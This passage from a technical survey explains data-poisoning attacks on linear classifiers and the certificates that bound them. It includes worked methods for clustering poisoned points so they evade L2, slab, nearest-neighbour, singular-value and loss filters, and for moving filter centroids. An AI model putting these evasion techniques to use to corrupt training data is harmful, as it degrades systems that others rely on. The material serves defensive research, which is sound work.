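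The training loss under the candidate attack matched the upper bound, as the regret argument predicts. Except at small ε, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the clean loss was also close to the bound, without the large gap seen in the one-dimensional example. The remaining difference between 4% and the certified 7% or 10% probably arises because the certificate uses hinge loss, which can be positive even for correctly classified points.

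The candidate attack was consistently the strongest of the three. Flipped labels did too little harm, and the gradient attack appeared to get stuck at positions that no small move could improve. On MNIST-1-7, the algorithm could have placed its points anywhere in the feasible set, but it put most of them near one spot on the edge, all with the same label.

The two text datasets were much easier to attack. Their word counts must be whole numbers, so finding the worst point requires solving an integer program, which is much slower. For the upper bound, the researchers allowed fractional word counts. This enlarges the set of allowed points, so the bound remains valid but may be higher than necessary. For the attack, they used an approximate integer solver on Enron. IMDB was too large for that solver, so they randomly rounded the fractional counts to whole numbers.

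Both shortcuts widen the gap between the bound and the attack, and on text the gap was large. A defender then cannot tell how much closer to the bound a better attack could get. The IMDB attack still raised the test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data, or 750 added reviews. Label flipping failed again, and the gradient attack does not work with whole-number features.

The IMDB result matters in practice even though no one can build an oracle filter. If an attacker can defeat a filter that uses the true centroids, a defender has little reason to trust the same filter with estimated centroids. The good results on images do not show that a filter with estimated centroids is safe, because an attacker may be able to move those centroids.

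### Where the certificate applies

The defender needs the clean data to calculate U(θ), both for the clean loss and for the true centroids. A defender who already had clean data at deployment would not need the filter, so Steinhardt and colleagues present the certificate as a way to test a filter at the design stage. A company building an image classifier, for example, could check its filter on several image datasets it knows are clean. The result would give the company more confidence in the design but would not guarantee the performance of the finished system.

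The loss must also be convex. The definition of M assumes that training finds the best weights for the poisoned data. With a non-convex loss, such as that of a neural network, the attacker might steer training towards a poor local minimum and cause more harm than M. The algorithm could still generate candidate attacks, but U* would no longer be a valid bound.

The defender must also find the worst feasible point efficiently. For SVMs and logistic regression, this only requires minimising the margin, which is linear in x and can often be minimised even when the features are discrete. The method could therefore cover filters other than the L2 and slab rules, such as one that uses a language model to reject implausible text.

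### An attacker who reacts during training

In this game the attacker chooses all the poisoned points before training begins. An attacker has more freedom against a system that keeps learning from its users, because they can choose each new point based on the model's current state. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extended certificates to this case.

In their setting, examples arrive one at a time, and each is poisoned with probability ε. The attacker sees the current weights and picks any point from a permitted set, which can represent the points that a filter would accept. The certificate limits the average loss over a long run. To derive it, choose any function V of the weights. Once training has settled into a steady pattern, the average change in V per step is zero, so adding that change to the loss leaves the long-run average the same. The average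 loss therefore cannot exceed the largest value of

(loss of θ) + (expected V after the next step) − V(θ)

over all weights and all permitted poisoned points. Every choice of V gives a valid bound, just as every θ does in U(θ), and a well-chosen V gives a low one. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions, for which the problem becomes convex.

They worked this out for estimating a mean and for a linear classifier with the hinge loss. The classifier's inputs have length at most 1, and an L2 penalty keeps its weights bounded. The penalty matters because restricting inputs to a ball around the origin did not protect the unpenalised online learner of Wang and colleagues.

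The researchers tested the certificate on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with ε from 1% to 5%. They tried label flips and two gradient attacks that recalculated the poisoned point at every step. All the resulting losses stayed below the certificate, as a valid bound requires. However, these attacks were simple, so the results do not show how close the bound is to the true worst case.

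They also used the certificate to choose the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. For a classifier of the digits 1 and 7, for example, they looked for settings that balanced accuracy and certified loss on other pairs, such as 4 and 9. This reduces the need for clean data from the task itself, but the defender still needs clean data from similar tasks.

### Certificates that follow the training run

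Other certificates don't assume that training finds the best possible weights. They follow the actual sequence of updates and work out which weights an attacker could make it produce, so they can cover neural networks as well as linear models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes Abstract Gradient Training, a method that keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each update, it calculates the smallest and largest change that the permitted poisoning could cause and moves the limits accordingly. A prediction is certified if every combination of weights within the final limits gives the same label.

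If the attacker can insert arbitrary points, the method also needs gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length before the update. For a linear classifier, this has much the same effect as the L2 filter, because both limit how much a single point can change the weights in each update.

The one-dimensional example shows why such limits become loose. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each batch has 100 points, and the attacker can move any three of them by up to 3. A clean point pulls θ up with strength 1, while a poisoned one can pull it up with strength 4 or down with strength 2. By this calculation, each update raises θ by between 0.091 and 0.109, so after ten updates θ lies between 0.91 and 1.09.

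The range now includes 1, where the clean points stop pulling. To find the new lower limit, plain interval arithmetic combines the lowest weight, 0.91, with the least favourable pull anywhere in the range, which is none from the clean points. But a model at 0.91 would still receive their full pull. The calculated lower limit therefore falls by 0.006 at every update and reaches zero about 150 updates later, when the method can no longer certify any prediction. No attack could actually take θ below 0.99 after the eleventh update.

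In experiments on a household electricity dataset, the limits also became looser with wider or deeper networks and with stronger attacks, and they loosened faster at higher learning rates. Larger batches helped because the method allows a fixed number of poisoned points per batch, and a larger batch dilutes their influence. The researchers note that useful results often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

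The method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, so the researchers could apply it to the final layers of networks for retinal scans and for steering a car, after training the earlier layers on data they assumed to be clean. In the retinal test, each batch held 6,000 images, half of them from a possibly poisoned class. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to lower the certified accuracy to that of the network before this final training. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never beat an ensemble of 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data, although the ensemble requires changing the learner.

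*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) addresses the loosening by solving each update exactly. It describes the whole update jointly, which preserves the link between each pull and the weight it goes with. In the one-dimensional example, this would keep the lower limit at 0.994 permanently. The method requires solving two optimisation problems per weight at every update. Between updates it still keeps only a separate range for each weight, because the researchers considered an exact description of the entire training run computationally infeasible.

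*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) showed that computing the worst case exactly is feasible for very small problems. It puts the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test into a single mixed-integer program, which combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no decisions. Much like the 2017 algorithm, the solver approaches the worst case from both sides. Every valid solution it finds is a real attack, and its current upper bound certifies that no attack can do more damage. When the strongest attack found reaches that bound, the answer is exact for that training run, with none of the approximations in steps 1 to 3.

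All the tests used linear models and at most 320 training points. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking crescents, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound. The earlier interval methods could not certify any predictions on these small datasets.

The exact result also applies only to one random starting point and one order of the training data, as do the results of the interval methods. The attacker in these tests alters or replaces existing points, while the attacker in the 2017 game adds new ones. The 2017 certificate ran on the whole IMDB training set, but its bound there was loose.

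## What happens when the attacker can move the filter itself?

In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centroids from a training set that includes the poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues call a filter built this way data-dependent. The attacker's points shift the centroids as well as the classifier, so the filter starts to accept points that an oracle filter would reject. This usually makes little difference when 3% of the data is poisoned, but at 30% it can make a good filter almost useless.

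### How far a centroid moves

Suppose each class has 0.5n clean points, the L2 filter's radius is fixed at r, and the attacker puts all εn poisoned points at one spot in one class. At ε = 0.3, the poison makes up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class. If the spot is at distance D from the clean centroid, the new centroid lies 37.5% of the way towards it. The filter measures distance from the new centroid, which is only 0.625D from the poison, so the poison passes if D is at most 1.6r. At ε = 0.03, the poison makes up 5.7% of the class, and the limit is 1.06r.

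In general, the limit is (1 + ε/q)r, where q is the class's share of the clean data, so a smaller class is easier to move. For the spam class in Enron, where q is about 0.3, the limit is 1.10r at ε = 0.03.

A displaced centroid can also make the filter discard clean data. At ε = 0.3, poison at distance 1.6r moves the centroid by 0.6r. In the 900-feature example with a radius of 31, a typical clean point of that class is then about 35 from the new centroid, so the filter keeps the poison and discards practically every clean point in the class. Setting the radius as a percentile of the mixture avoids this, but there is then far more poison than a 5% removal quota can cover.

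The attacker can also add points that it expects the filter to discard. In a class of 999 clean points, one added point at distance 1,000r from the centroid moves the centroid by r. The filter discards that point, but it measures all the others from the shifted centroid. Koh and colleagues remark that a single distant point cannot move the centroid arbitrarily because the L2 filter would remove it. This protects the defender only if the defender recalculates the centroids after removing the point.

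### How the slab turns

If one centroid moves sideways, the line joining the two centroids turns, and the slab turns with it.

We can write each position in the 900-feature example as a pair, with the informative feature first and one irrelevant feature second. The clean centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). At ε = 0.3, the attacker puts all the poison at (−7.6, 3.2) with the label +1.

1. The poison pulls the positive centroid 37.5% of the way towards itself, to (−1.6, 1.2).
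2. The line from the negative centroid to the new positive one has direction (0.4, 1.2), which is 72 degrees away from the original line.
3. The poison's displacement from the new positive centroid is (−6, 2). Its slab score is |0.4 × (−6) + 1.2 × 2| = 0.

The poison lies far beyond the opposite centroid and still gets a perfect score. An oracle slab of two standard deviations would reject it.

For a strongly regularised SVM, the clean data contribute (2, 0) to the weights and the poison contributes 0.3 × (−7.6, 3.2), for a total of (−0.28, 0.96). These weights give a test error of 71%. With oracle versions of both filters and an L2 radius of 30, the attacker could raise the test error to at most about 33% at this ε.

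### Four points and a 7 × 7 matrix

Against a fixed filter and fixed weights θ, the attacker's best choice is a single location. Against a movable filter, some points may be worth adding only for their effect on the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that four locations are still enough. They allow the attacker to divide the poison among locations in any proportions, and then merge points:

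1. Take two poisoned points with the same label whose margins under θ are both below 1, and move both to their weighted average.
2. The class centroid does not change, so neither does the filter.
3. The merged point passes, because for given centroids the L2 and slab filters accept a convex set, which contains every average of its points.
4. The hinge loss is a straight line below margin 1, so the total loss stays the same.

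The same merging works for two points with margins of 1 or more, since both have zero loss before and after. This leaves at most one point of each kind in each class, and the zero-loss points only move the centroids.

Finding four points with 784 features each is still a large problem, but the filter scores and losses depend only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four poisoned points, the two clean centroids and θ. These products form a 7 × 7 matrix. Once the proportions are fixed, every constraint is linear in the matrix's entries. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means no combination of the seven vectors has a negative squared length. Maximising a linear quantity under these conditions is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The researchers then reconstruct the four points from the matrix. They try many random proportions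 and keep the best result.

The method has three limitations. A random search can miss the best proportions, which would make the calculated upper bound slightly too low. The program requires every poisoned point to pass the filter, so it doesn't cover an attacker who is willing to lose some points to the filter. It also cannot express limits on single features, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, because these are not inner products between the seven vectors.

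### Why the guarantee fails

Against an oracle filter, the 2017 algorithm combines the worst points from all the rounds into its attack. This works because the feasible set is fixed, so any mixture of points from it also passes the filter.

This step fails when the attacker can move the filter. At ε = 0.3, an attacker could put all the poison 1.6r to the left of the clean centroid, or all of it 1.6r to the right, and the filter would accept it either way. If the attacker puts half on each side, the centroid doesn't move, so all the poison is 1.6r away from it and the filter rejects it.

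Letting the attacker move second still gives a valid upper bound in principle, but no theorem now limits the difference between the bound and the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore draw εn points from each round's solution, test each set as a candidate attack, and keep the best one.

### What the experiments found

At ε = 0.3, this attack raised the test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40% and the average hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, it raised the test error from 1% to 22%. With the oracle filter, no attack had raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The attack put nearly all its weight on one point far beyond the opposite centroid, much as in the example above.

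MNIST-1-7 remained safe up to ε = 0.05, where the highest training loss was 0.12. That loss alone would allow an error rate of up to 12%, which is a weaker assurance than the 7% limit for the oracle filter with six times as much poison.

Koh and colleagues addressed the same problem by repeatedly re-fitting the filter while constructing the attack. The attacker fits the filter to the clean data, moves the poison to do more harm within that filter, re-fits the filter to the new mixture of clean and poisoned data, and repeats the last two steps until the poison stops changing. In a test on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, the attack with re-fitting increased test error by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for an attack planned against the clean-data filter. The defender fitted its filter to the poisoned data in both cases.

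Both increases are far below the 39 points of the 2017 attack. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have tuned their method poorly, or that gradient methods may work badly when the poisoned fraction is large. Their attack also had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, which may explain part of the difference.

At ε = 0.03, re-fitting added only a few percentage points to the error on Enron. The centroids move less at this level, and re-fitting mainly helps the attacker turn the slab. The attacker can therefore gain little more than the error that the slab was preventing, which on Enron was only a few points. Koh and colleagues dropped re-fitting from their later attacks for this reason.

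The 900-feature example behaves the same way. At ε = 0.03, the attacker can turn the slab by about 27 degrees, enough to make it useless against the most harmful poison, but the test error rises only from 3.4% to 3.8%. About half of that increase comes from the slab and half from the 6% gain in permitted distance.

### Centroids from a trusted set

The most direct remedy is to calculate the centroids from data the attacker cannot tamper with, as Wang and colleagues did. With enough trusted data, the filter is close to an oracle filter.

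In high dimensions, the defender may need many trusted points to estimate the centroids accurately. A centroid estimated from m clean points with d independent features of standard deviation 1 is typically off by √(d/m). With 900 features and 100 trusted points per class, the error is 3, more than an attacker could cause by poisoning 3% of a large training set. An error of 3 hardly affects an L2 filter with a radius of 31, but the errors in the two centroids would typically turn the slab by about 47 degrees even without an attack. To bring the error down to 0.5, the defender would need 3,600 trusted points per class. As Koh and colleagues point out, a defender with that much trusted data could train on it alone.

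The trusted set must also be clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) states that five representative defences collapse even when less than 1% of their trusted set is poisoned. It cites *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), whose abstract makes a similar claim that the paper's own measurements only partly support.

| Defence | Poison in trusted set | What was measured | With clean set | With poisoned set | Baseline |
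|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (guessing) |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Score for recognising backdoored models | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% (guessing) |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Success rate of the backdoor | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% (no defence) |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Success rate of the backdoor | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% (no defence) |
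| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy after training on wrong labels | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% (no defence) |

Only I-BAU failed with less than 1% poison. Two others failed at 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy at 20%. The table gives only one poisoning level per defence, so some may fail at lower levels.

None of the five is a centroid filter, and a centroid degrades more gradually. If 1% of the trusted points in a class are poisoned and lie at a distance of 30 from the centre, they move the centroid by 0.3. A much more distant point would do more harm but should also be easier to notice in a small set.

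A defender without a trusted set cannot easily create one with the same kind of filter. Zeng and colleagues tried selecting the images closest to their class average. Against the BadNets backdoor attack, 63% of the selected images were clean, compared with 66.7% for random selection. Against two attacks that alter images but leave their labels correct, the method only matched random selection. It did better against flipped labels, where 92% of the selected images were clean, compared with 83.3% for random selection. People were also good at spotting wrong labels, though they missed some. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators in Zeng's study missed over 86% of the poisoned images that kept their correct labels.

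### Robust estimates of the centre

Another option is to keep the untrusted data but replace the average with an estimate that outliers affect less, such as the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each feature separately. As long as the sacrificed points are a minority of the class, they can move this centre only a limited distance, no matter how far away they are.

Small shifts in the medians of many features add up. At ε = 0.03, when the classes are balanced, an attacker can move each median from the 50th to the 53rd percentile of the clean data, or 0.075 standard deviations. Over 900 features, the total shift is 0.075 × √900, or about 2.3. The ordinary average moves by at most 1.8 if all the poison has to pass an L2 filter of radius 30, so the median is slightly worse against this attacker.

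The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* notes that it is quick to compute and often more robust than the average. But *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains that an attacker who puts all the outliers in the same direction can still cause an error that grows like ε√d. In the example, the shift is again about 1.8.

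The Tukey median avoids this growth because it is a centre chosen to be close to the median in every direction, not only along each feature. With enough normally distributed data that has equal spread in all directions, its error is proportional to ε and does not grow with d. However, the fastest known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in d, which is too slow for 900 features. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) aimed for estimators that have provable guarantees and are fast enough to use.

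*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* describes a fast method that finds the direction in which the data vary most and prunes points far out along it. In the example, a 3% attacker's cluster at distance 30 passes the L2 filter and can pass an oracle slab, but this method easily detects it because it raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 49. To keep the variance below 2, the attacker would have to move the cluster to within about 4.3 of the centre, where it would shift the average by only 0.25.

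The same reasoning explains why, in general, a robust estimate can keep its error to the order of σ√ε, with no factor of √d, if the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. On real data, the threshold is hard to choose because clean features often vary together. Some directions then have a large variance even without an attack, and poison in those directions can go undetected.

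Even a perfect estimate of the centre would only make the data-dependent filter equivalent to an oracle filter, which uses the true centroids. That would undo most of the damage on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish at ε = 0.3, but it would not protect the IMDB reviews, where the attack succeeded even with the true centroids. Estimating the centre robustly is therefore a more limited remedy than training the classifier by a robust method.

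## How can poisoned points look normal to several filters at once?

An attacker may not know which of several filters a defender will use. Many attacks fail because their designers did not plan for any filter. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reports that outlier detection could catch such attacks on linear classifiers, even when data were scarce compared with the number of features. Koh and colleagues found that none of the older attacks they tried could evade their five filters: L2, slab, loss, singular-value and nearest-neighbour. They then designed attacks that could, and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the test error significantly whichever filter the defender used.

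An attacker can put many poisoned points in the same place, which helps them pass the nearest-neighbour, singular-value and loss filters. If that place is also within the limits of the L2 and slab filters, the points pass those too.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants to choose poisoned points D_p so that the model the defender learns has a high test error. Koh and colleagues make this more manageable by assuming that the filter discards no clean points. They also replace the error rate with the average hinge loss on the test data. A small move of a poisoned point usually changes no test label, so the error rate gives no hint about which way to move it. The problem is then to

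maximise L(θ̂; D_test) over all sets D_p of εn points in the feasible set F,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises the SVM's training objective on D_c and D_p together.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. The attacker can change θ̂ only through the defender's training, so checking a candidate attack means training a model on it. The minimax loss behind the 2017 certificate also had one optimisation inside another, but the attacker maximised the same training loss that the defender minimised, so the order of the two optimisations could be swapped. Here the attacker tries to raise the test loss while the defender minimises the training loss, so that method does not apply.

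Another difficulty is that small changes to the poisoned points may not affect the loss. In the one-dimensional example from the discussion of certificates, 3% poison at −a with label +1 causes no loss on the clean points until a passes 33.3, where the weight suddenly changes sign. A search that starts at a = 10 and tries small moves will find no improvement in either direction.

Real problems also have far more variables. An attack on Enron with 124 emails of 5,116 word counts each has about 635,000 variables, and one on IMDB with 750 reviews has about 67 million. No practical method can solve such bilevel problems exactly in general.

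Some attacks avoid the bilevel problem. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, place wrongly labelled points where the other class is densest, without training the target model. On training sets of 300 to 400 images, this did about as well as bilevel attacks on linear classifiers, and sometimes better. However, its only constraint on the points is a permitted range for each feature. In the 900-feature example, a point at the centre of the wrong class is 4 units from the centroid of its labelled class. It passes an L2 filter of radius 31, but a slab filter that allows 2 units removes it.

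### How a cluster passes three filters

The nearest-neighbour filter scores each point only by its distance to its fifth-closest neighbour, so six identical points all score zero, wherever they are. An attacker with 124 emails could make 20 such groups. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) also notes that this type of filter fails against poisoned points that lie close together.

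*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar weakness in a defence that relabels each point with the most common label among its neighbours. If enough of a poisoned point's neighbours are also poisoned, the false label is the most common one and the defence keeps it.

The singular-value filter keeps the directions that account for most of the data's squared length, and scores each point by its distance outside them. Suppose the 4,137 clean Enron emails have an average squared length of 100, and the weakest direction kept accounts for 1 of that 100. The attacker adds a point 10 units out in a direction in which the clean emails have no component. That point adds only 0.024 to the average squared length, so the filter drops its direction and the point scores 10. If all 124 poisoned points lie in that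 direction, they add 3.0, which is more than the weakest kept direction accounts for. The filter then keeps their direction too, and their scores fall to nearly zero.

In the loss filter's first round of training, a loss of 1 on a single email adds only 0.00023 to the average training loss, but the same loss on 124 identical emails adds 0.029. Any change to the weights that fits one copy fits them all, so fitting the cluster can lower the average loss much more than fitting a single email. But if fitting the cluster would raise the loss on the clean data too much, the cluster keeps a high loss and the filter discards it.

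### Constraints for the L2 and slab filters

Adding copies does not help in the same way against the L2 and slab filters, because they depend on the class centroids, which are more stable. The attacker therefore constrains the search so that every poisoned point has an L2 score of at most r_y and a slab score of at most s_y. Both constraints are convex, so the points that satisfy them form a convex set. If a step of the search takes a point outside this set, the attacker moves it to the nearest permitted point, which standard software can find. Limits on the data, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, become further constraints.

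The attacker has to leave a small margin because adding poisoned points increases the number of points the defender removes. In the earlier Enron example, the defender removes 68 messages from a spam class that includes 124 poisoned ones. Only 62 clean messages lie beyond the 95th percentile of the clean spam, so the other six come from just inside that radius, where the attacker may have put the poison. Keeping the poison just inside the 94.5th percentile avoids losing any of it.

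The 900-feature example shows how the two methods work together. The data contain 10,000 clean points and 300 poisoned points. The poisoned points all have label +1 and lie at the same spot, which is −12 on the informative feature, 28 on one irrelevant feature and 0 on all the others. The attacker can find this spot by re-fitting the filters to the poisoned data. The defender calculates every score from the clean and poisoned points together and uses a strongly regularised SVM for the loss filter.

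| Filter | Score of the poison | Score of a typical clean point |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 29.5 | 30 |
| Slab, as a distance | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0 | about 40 |
| Singular-value | nearly 0 | about 7 |
| Loss | slightly below average | average |

All five filters rate the poison as at least as normal as a typical clean point, although it lies well beyond the opposite centroid on the feature that matters. The test error is still only 3.8%.

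### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, putting all the poison in a few places does not weaken an attack. Suppose the defender discards every point outside a fixed feasible set, which is convex for each class, and then trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Any weight vector that the attacker can produce with some number of poisoned points can then be produced with the same number or fewer, placed at just two locations, one for each class. This may require a fractional number of copies at each location.

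The proof for the hinge loss uses the gradients of the poisoned points. Let θ̂ be the weights that the original attack produces. The penalty makes the training objective strictly convex, so θ̂ is the only point where the total gradient is zero:

λθ̂ + (sum of clean gradients) + (sum of poisoned gradients) = 0.

The poisoned points affect this equation only through the sum of their gradients. Any other set of points with the same sum at θ̂ will therefore produce the same weights. The attacker can construct such a set as follows:

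1. Drop every poisoned point with a margin above 1, because its gradient is zero.
2. Take the m remaining points with label +1, and suppose that their margins are all below 1. The gradient of each point x is −x, so the gradients add up to −m times the average point x̄.
3. Replace these m points with m copies of x̄. The feasible set is convex, so it contains x̄. The margin of x̄ is the average of the m margins, so it is also below 1, and the gradient of each copy is −x̄. The sum has not changed.
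4. Do the same for the points with label −1.

For example, let θ̂ = (1, 0), and take three points with label +1 at (−3, 0), (−1, 4) and (2, 1). Their margins are −3, −1 and 2, and their gradients are (3, 0), (1, −4) and (0, 0). The attacker can drop the last point and replace the other two with two copies of (−2, 2). The gradients still add up to (4, −4).

The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of exactly 1, so training may use any fraction of the full gradient for a point there. The point then enters the average as a fractional copy, weighted by that fraction.

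In logistic regression, no points have zero gradient, so the attacker can't drop any. The gradients also have different weights, so the attacker replaces points with their weighted average. Suppose two points in the same class have margins of −2 and 2. Their gradients have weights of 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1. The average using these weights has a margin of about −1.5 and a gradient weight of 0.82, so 1.2 copies of it can replace both points. More generally, the theorem covers losses of the form c(−margin), where c is convex and increasing and c″/c′ never increases.

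### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the filter stays fixed when the attacker replaces the points, but a real defender would refit it to the new data. Averaging the points in a class does not change the class centroid, so the L2 and slab scores shift only if the attacker drops points or changes the number of copies. Changes in the other filters are harder to predict. Koh and colleagues argue that refitting these filters will probably favour the attacker, because the poison becomes more concentrated, but they do not prove this.

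The proof also uses the sum of the losses, not their average, so dropping a point does not change the penalty's relative weight. With an averaged loss and 3% poison, dropping points has the same effect as changing λ by at most about 3%.

The feasible sets of the L2, slab and singular-value filters are convex, and so is the loss filter's once its model is fixed. The nearest-neighbour filter's feasible set is generally not convex, but a large enough group of identical points still passes it.

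With more than two classes, the attacker may need more locations. A multi-class SVM has a weight vector for each class. A misclassified point shifts the weights of its labelled class and those of the highest-scoring rival class in opposite directions. The attacker can merge two points only if they share both the label and the rival. For k classes, there are k labels with k − 1 possible rivals each, so k(k − 1) locations are enough. That is 2 locations for two classes and 90 for the ten digits of MNIST.

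The theorem also makes the search much smaller. On Enron, an attacker using two locations has to choose about 10,000 word counts instead of 635,000, plus the number of copies at each location. The theorem does not give the locations, so the attacker still has to solve a bilevel problem to find them.

### Can the defender delete the duplicates?

Koh and colleagues note that an attacker can evade a defence that deletes repeated points by adding a small amount of random noise to each copy. In the 900-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature puts the copies about 4 units apart. That is still much closer together than clean points are, so the copies pass the nearest-neighbour filter. Their distance from the centroid rises only from 29.5 to 29.7. Most of the noise cancels out when training adds up the gradients, so the attack remains about as harmful.

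This reply works against a defender who deletes only exact duplicates. A defender could also discard points that are suspiciously close together, though none of the five filters does this. The attacker would need noise of about 0.94 in each feature to place the copies 40 units apart, as far apart as the nearest clean points. That noise alone would put every copy about 28 units from the centroid. With an L2 radius of 31.2, the attacker could then move the whole cluster only about 13 units in a common direction, which would raise the test error to about 2.5% instead of 3.8%.

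A rule against close neighbours therefore removes most of the damage in this example. It would be harder to use on real email, where newsletters and receipts may differ by only a few words, so the defender would have to decide how much legitimate mail to discard.

Li and colleagues instead look for clusters by fitting a mixture model to each class, which treats the class as a combination of several groups, hoping that the poison will collect in just a few of them. The defence then tries removing or revising each group and moving its points elsewhere. It keeps changes that lower the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of poor fit. The method requires no trusted data.

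The approach suits flipped labels well because those points usually fit better in another class. But the poisoned cluster in the 900-feature example fits far better as its own group than as part of either class. Moving its points would worsen the fit by more than the benefit of having fewer parameters, so the method might leave the cluster in place. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the defence.

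### Why word counts make the attack harder

A poisoned email must contain each word a whole number of times. The average of two such emails may have fractional word counts, so the feasible set is not convex and the two-location theorem does not apply directly. Gradient methods also need to make small changes, but word counts can only change by whole numbers.

Koh and colleagues therefore allow fractional counts during the search, so that the theorem applies, and then use randomised rounding to get whole numbers. A count of 2.3, for example, becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7. The average count is still 2.3, so on average rounding doesn't move the cluster.

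However, rounding increases the points' L2 norm. A count of 0.01 becomes 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its average stays at 0.01, but its expected square rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Over 5,000 such features, the expected squared norm is 50 instead of 0.5, so the email's typical norm rises from about 0.7 to about 7. A point that was safely inside the L2 radius during the search can end up well outside it.

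Rounding also breaks up the cluster. In this example, each rounded email contains about 50 of the 5,000 words, and two emails made from the same fractional point share only half a word on average, so they lie about 10 units apart. Rounding up a word with a large weight can also increase an email's loss enough for the loss filter to discard it.

Steinhardt and colleagues dealt with the extra length by using a smaller radius in the search. This leaves room for rounding but rules out some useful points, which generally weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. If x is the fractional point and x̂ the rounded one, the constraint is

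E‖x̂ − μ_y‖² = Σ f(x_i) − 2x·μ_y + ‖μ_y‖² ≤ r_y²,

where E denotes the average over the random rounding and f(x_i) is the expected square of the rounded count. Between whole numbers, f is a straight line:

- f(x) = x from 0 to 1
- f(x) = 3x − 2 from 1 to 2
- f(x) = 5x − 6 from 2 to 3

In general, the line from k to k + 1 is (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1), and f(x) is the largest value that any of these lines takes at x. The attacker can therefore make all the constraints linear by replacing each f(x_i) with a new variable t_i and requiring t_i to be at least as large as every line's value at x_i. Minimising a linear quantity, such as the margin of a poisoned point under fixed weights, is then a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. For each word, Koh and colleagues include only enough lines to cover its largest count in the dataset.

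The new constraint also changes which words the search selects. Under the ordinary L2 constraint, a hundredth of a word adds only 0.0001 to the squared length, so the search can include traces of thousands of words and stay within the limit. Under the new constraint, a hundredth of a word adds 0.01, a hundredth of what a whole word adds, so spreading the counts thinly no longer helps. With a limit of 50, for example, the search could include the 50 most useful words once each. Koh and colleagues report that the resulting counts are usually close to whole numbers, so rounding changes little.

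Nearly whole counts matter because the constraint limits only the average squared distance of a point's rounded copies. If a point had 5,000 counts of 0.01, the centroid were at the origin and the limit were 50, almost half of the copies would exceed the limit.

Koh and colleagues generate fewer rounded points and include two or three copies of each to make the points more concentrated. This weakens their reply about duplicates, because the final attack again contains exact copies. A defender who deleted the extra copies would reduce 124 poisoned Enron emails to 62 or about 41. The attacker could avoid this by changing one word in each copy, which would move the copy by only one unit.

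## How do min-max optimisation and its rivals find the poisoned points?

Two locations are enough to attack a two-class SVM, but the attacker still has to find them. In 2018, Koh and colleagues developed an improved min-max attack, the KKT attack and the influence attack. The model-targeted attack followed in 2020. In all except the influence attack, the attacker starts from a bad classifier they want the defender to learn, then searches for points that would produce it.

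### Why the basic min-max attack can miss

The basic min-max algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current weights. This raises the combined training loss on clean and poisoned points, but the attacker wants a high loss on test data, which resemble only the clean points. The combined loss is a good substitute for test loss as long as the trained model fits the poison. But when ε is small, training may reach a lower total loss by fitting the clean points and leaving the poison misclassified.

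In the one-dimensional example from the discussion of certificates, with ε = 0.03 and a radius of 10, the strongest attack by this measure forces a combined loss of 0.30 but causes no errors on the clean points. A filter that discards the 5% of points with the highest loss would also remove all the poisoned points, since every clean point has zero loss.

No attack could succeed in that example at this radius, but with a second feature, the same algorithm can miss an attack that would succeed. Suppose 90% of the clean points lie at (1, 0) with label +1 or at (−1, 0) with label −1. The remaining 10%, a minority group, lie at (0, 1) with label +1 or at (0, −1) with label −1. The classes are equally common. Training uses a very small L2 penalty to break ties, and on clean data it gives the weights (1, 1) and zero loss. The filter is deliberately loose and accepts any point within 10 of the true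 centroid of its class.

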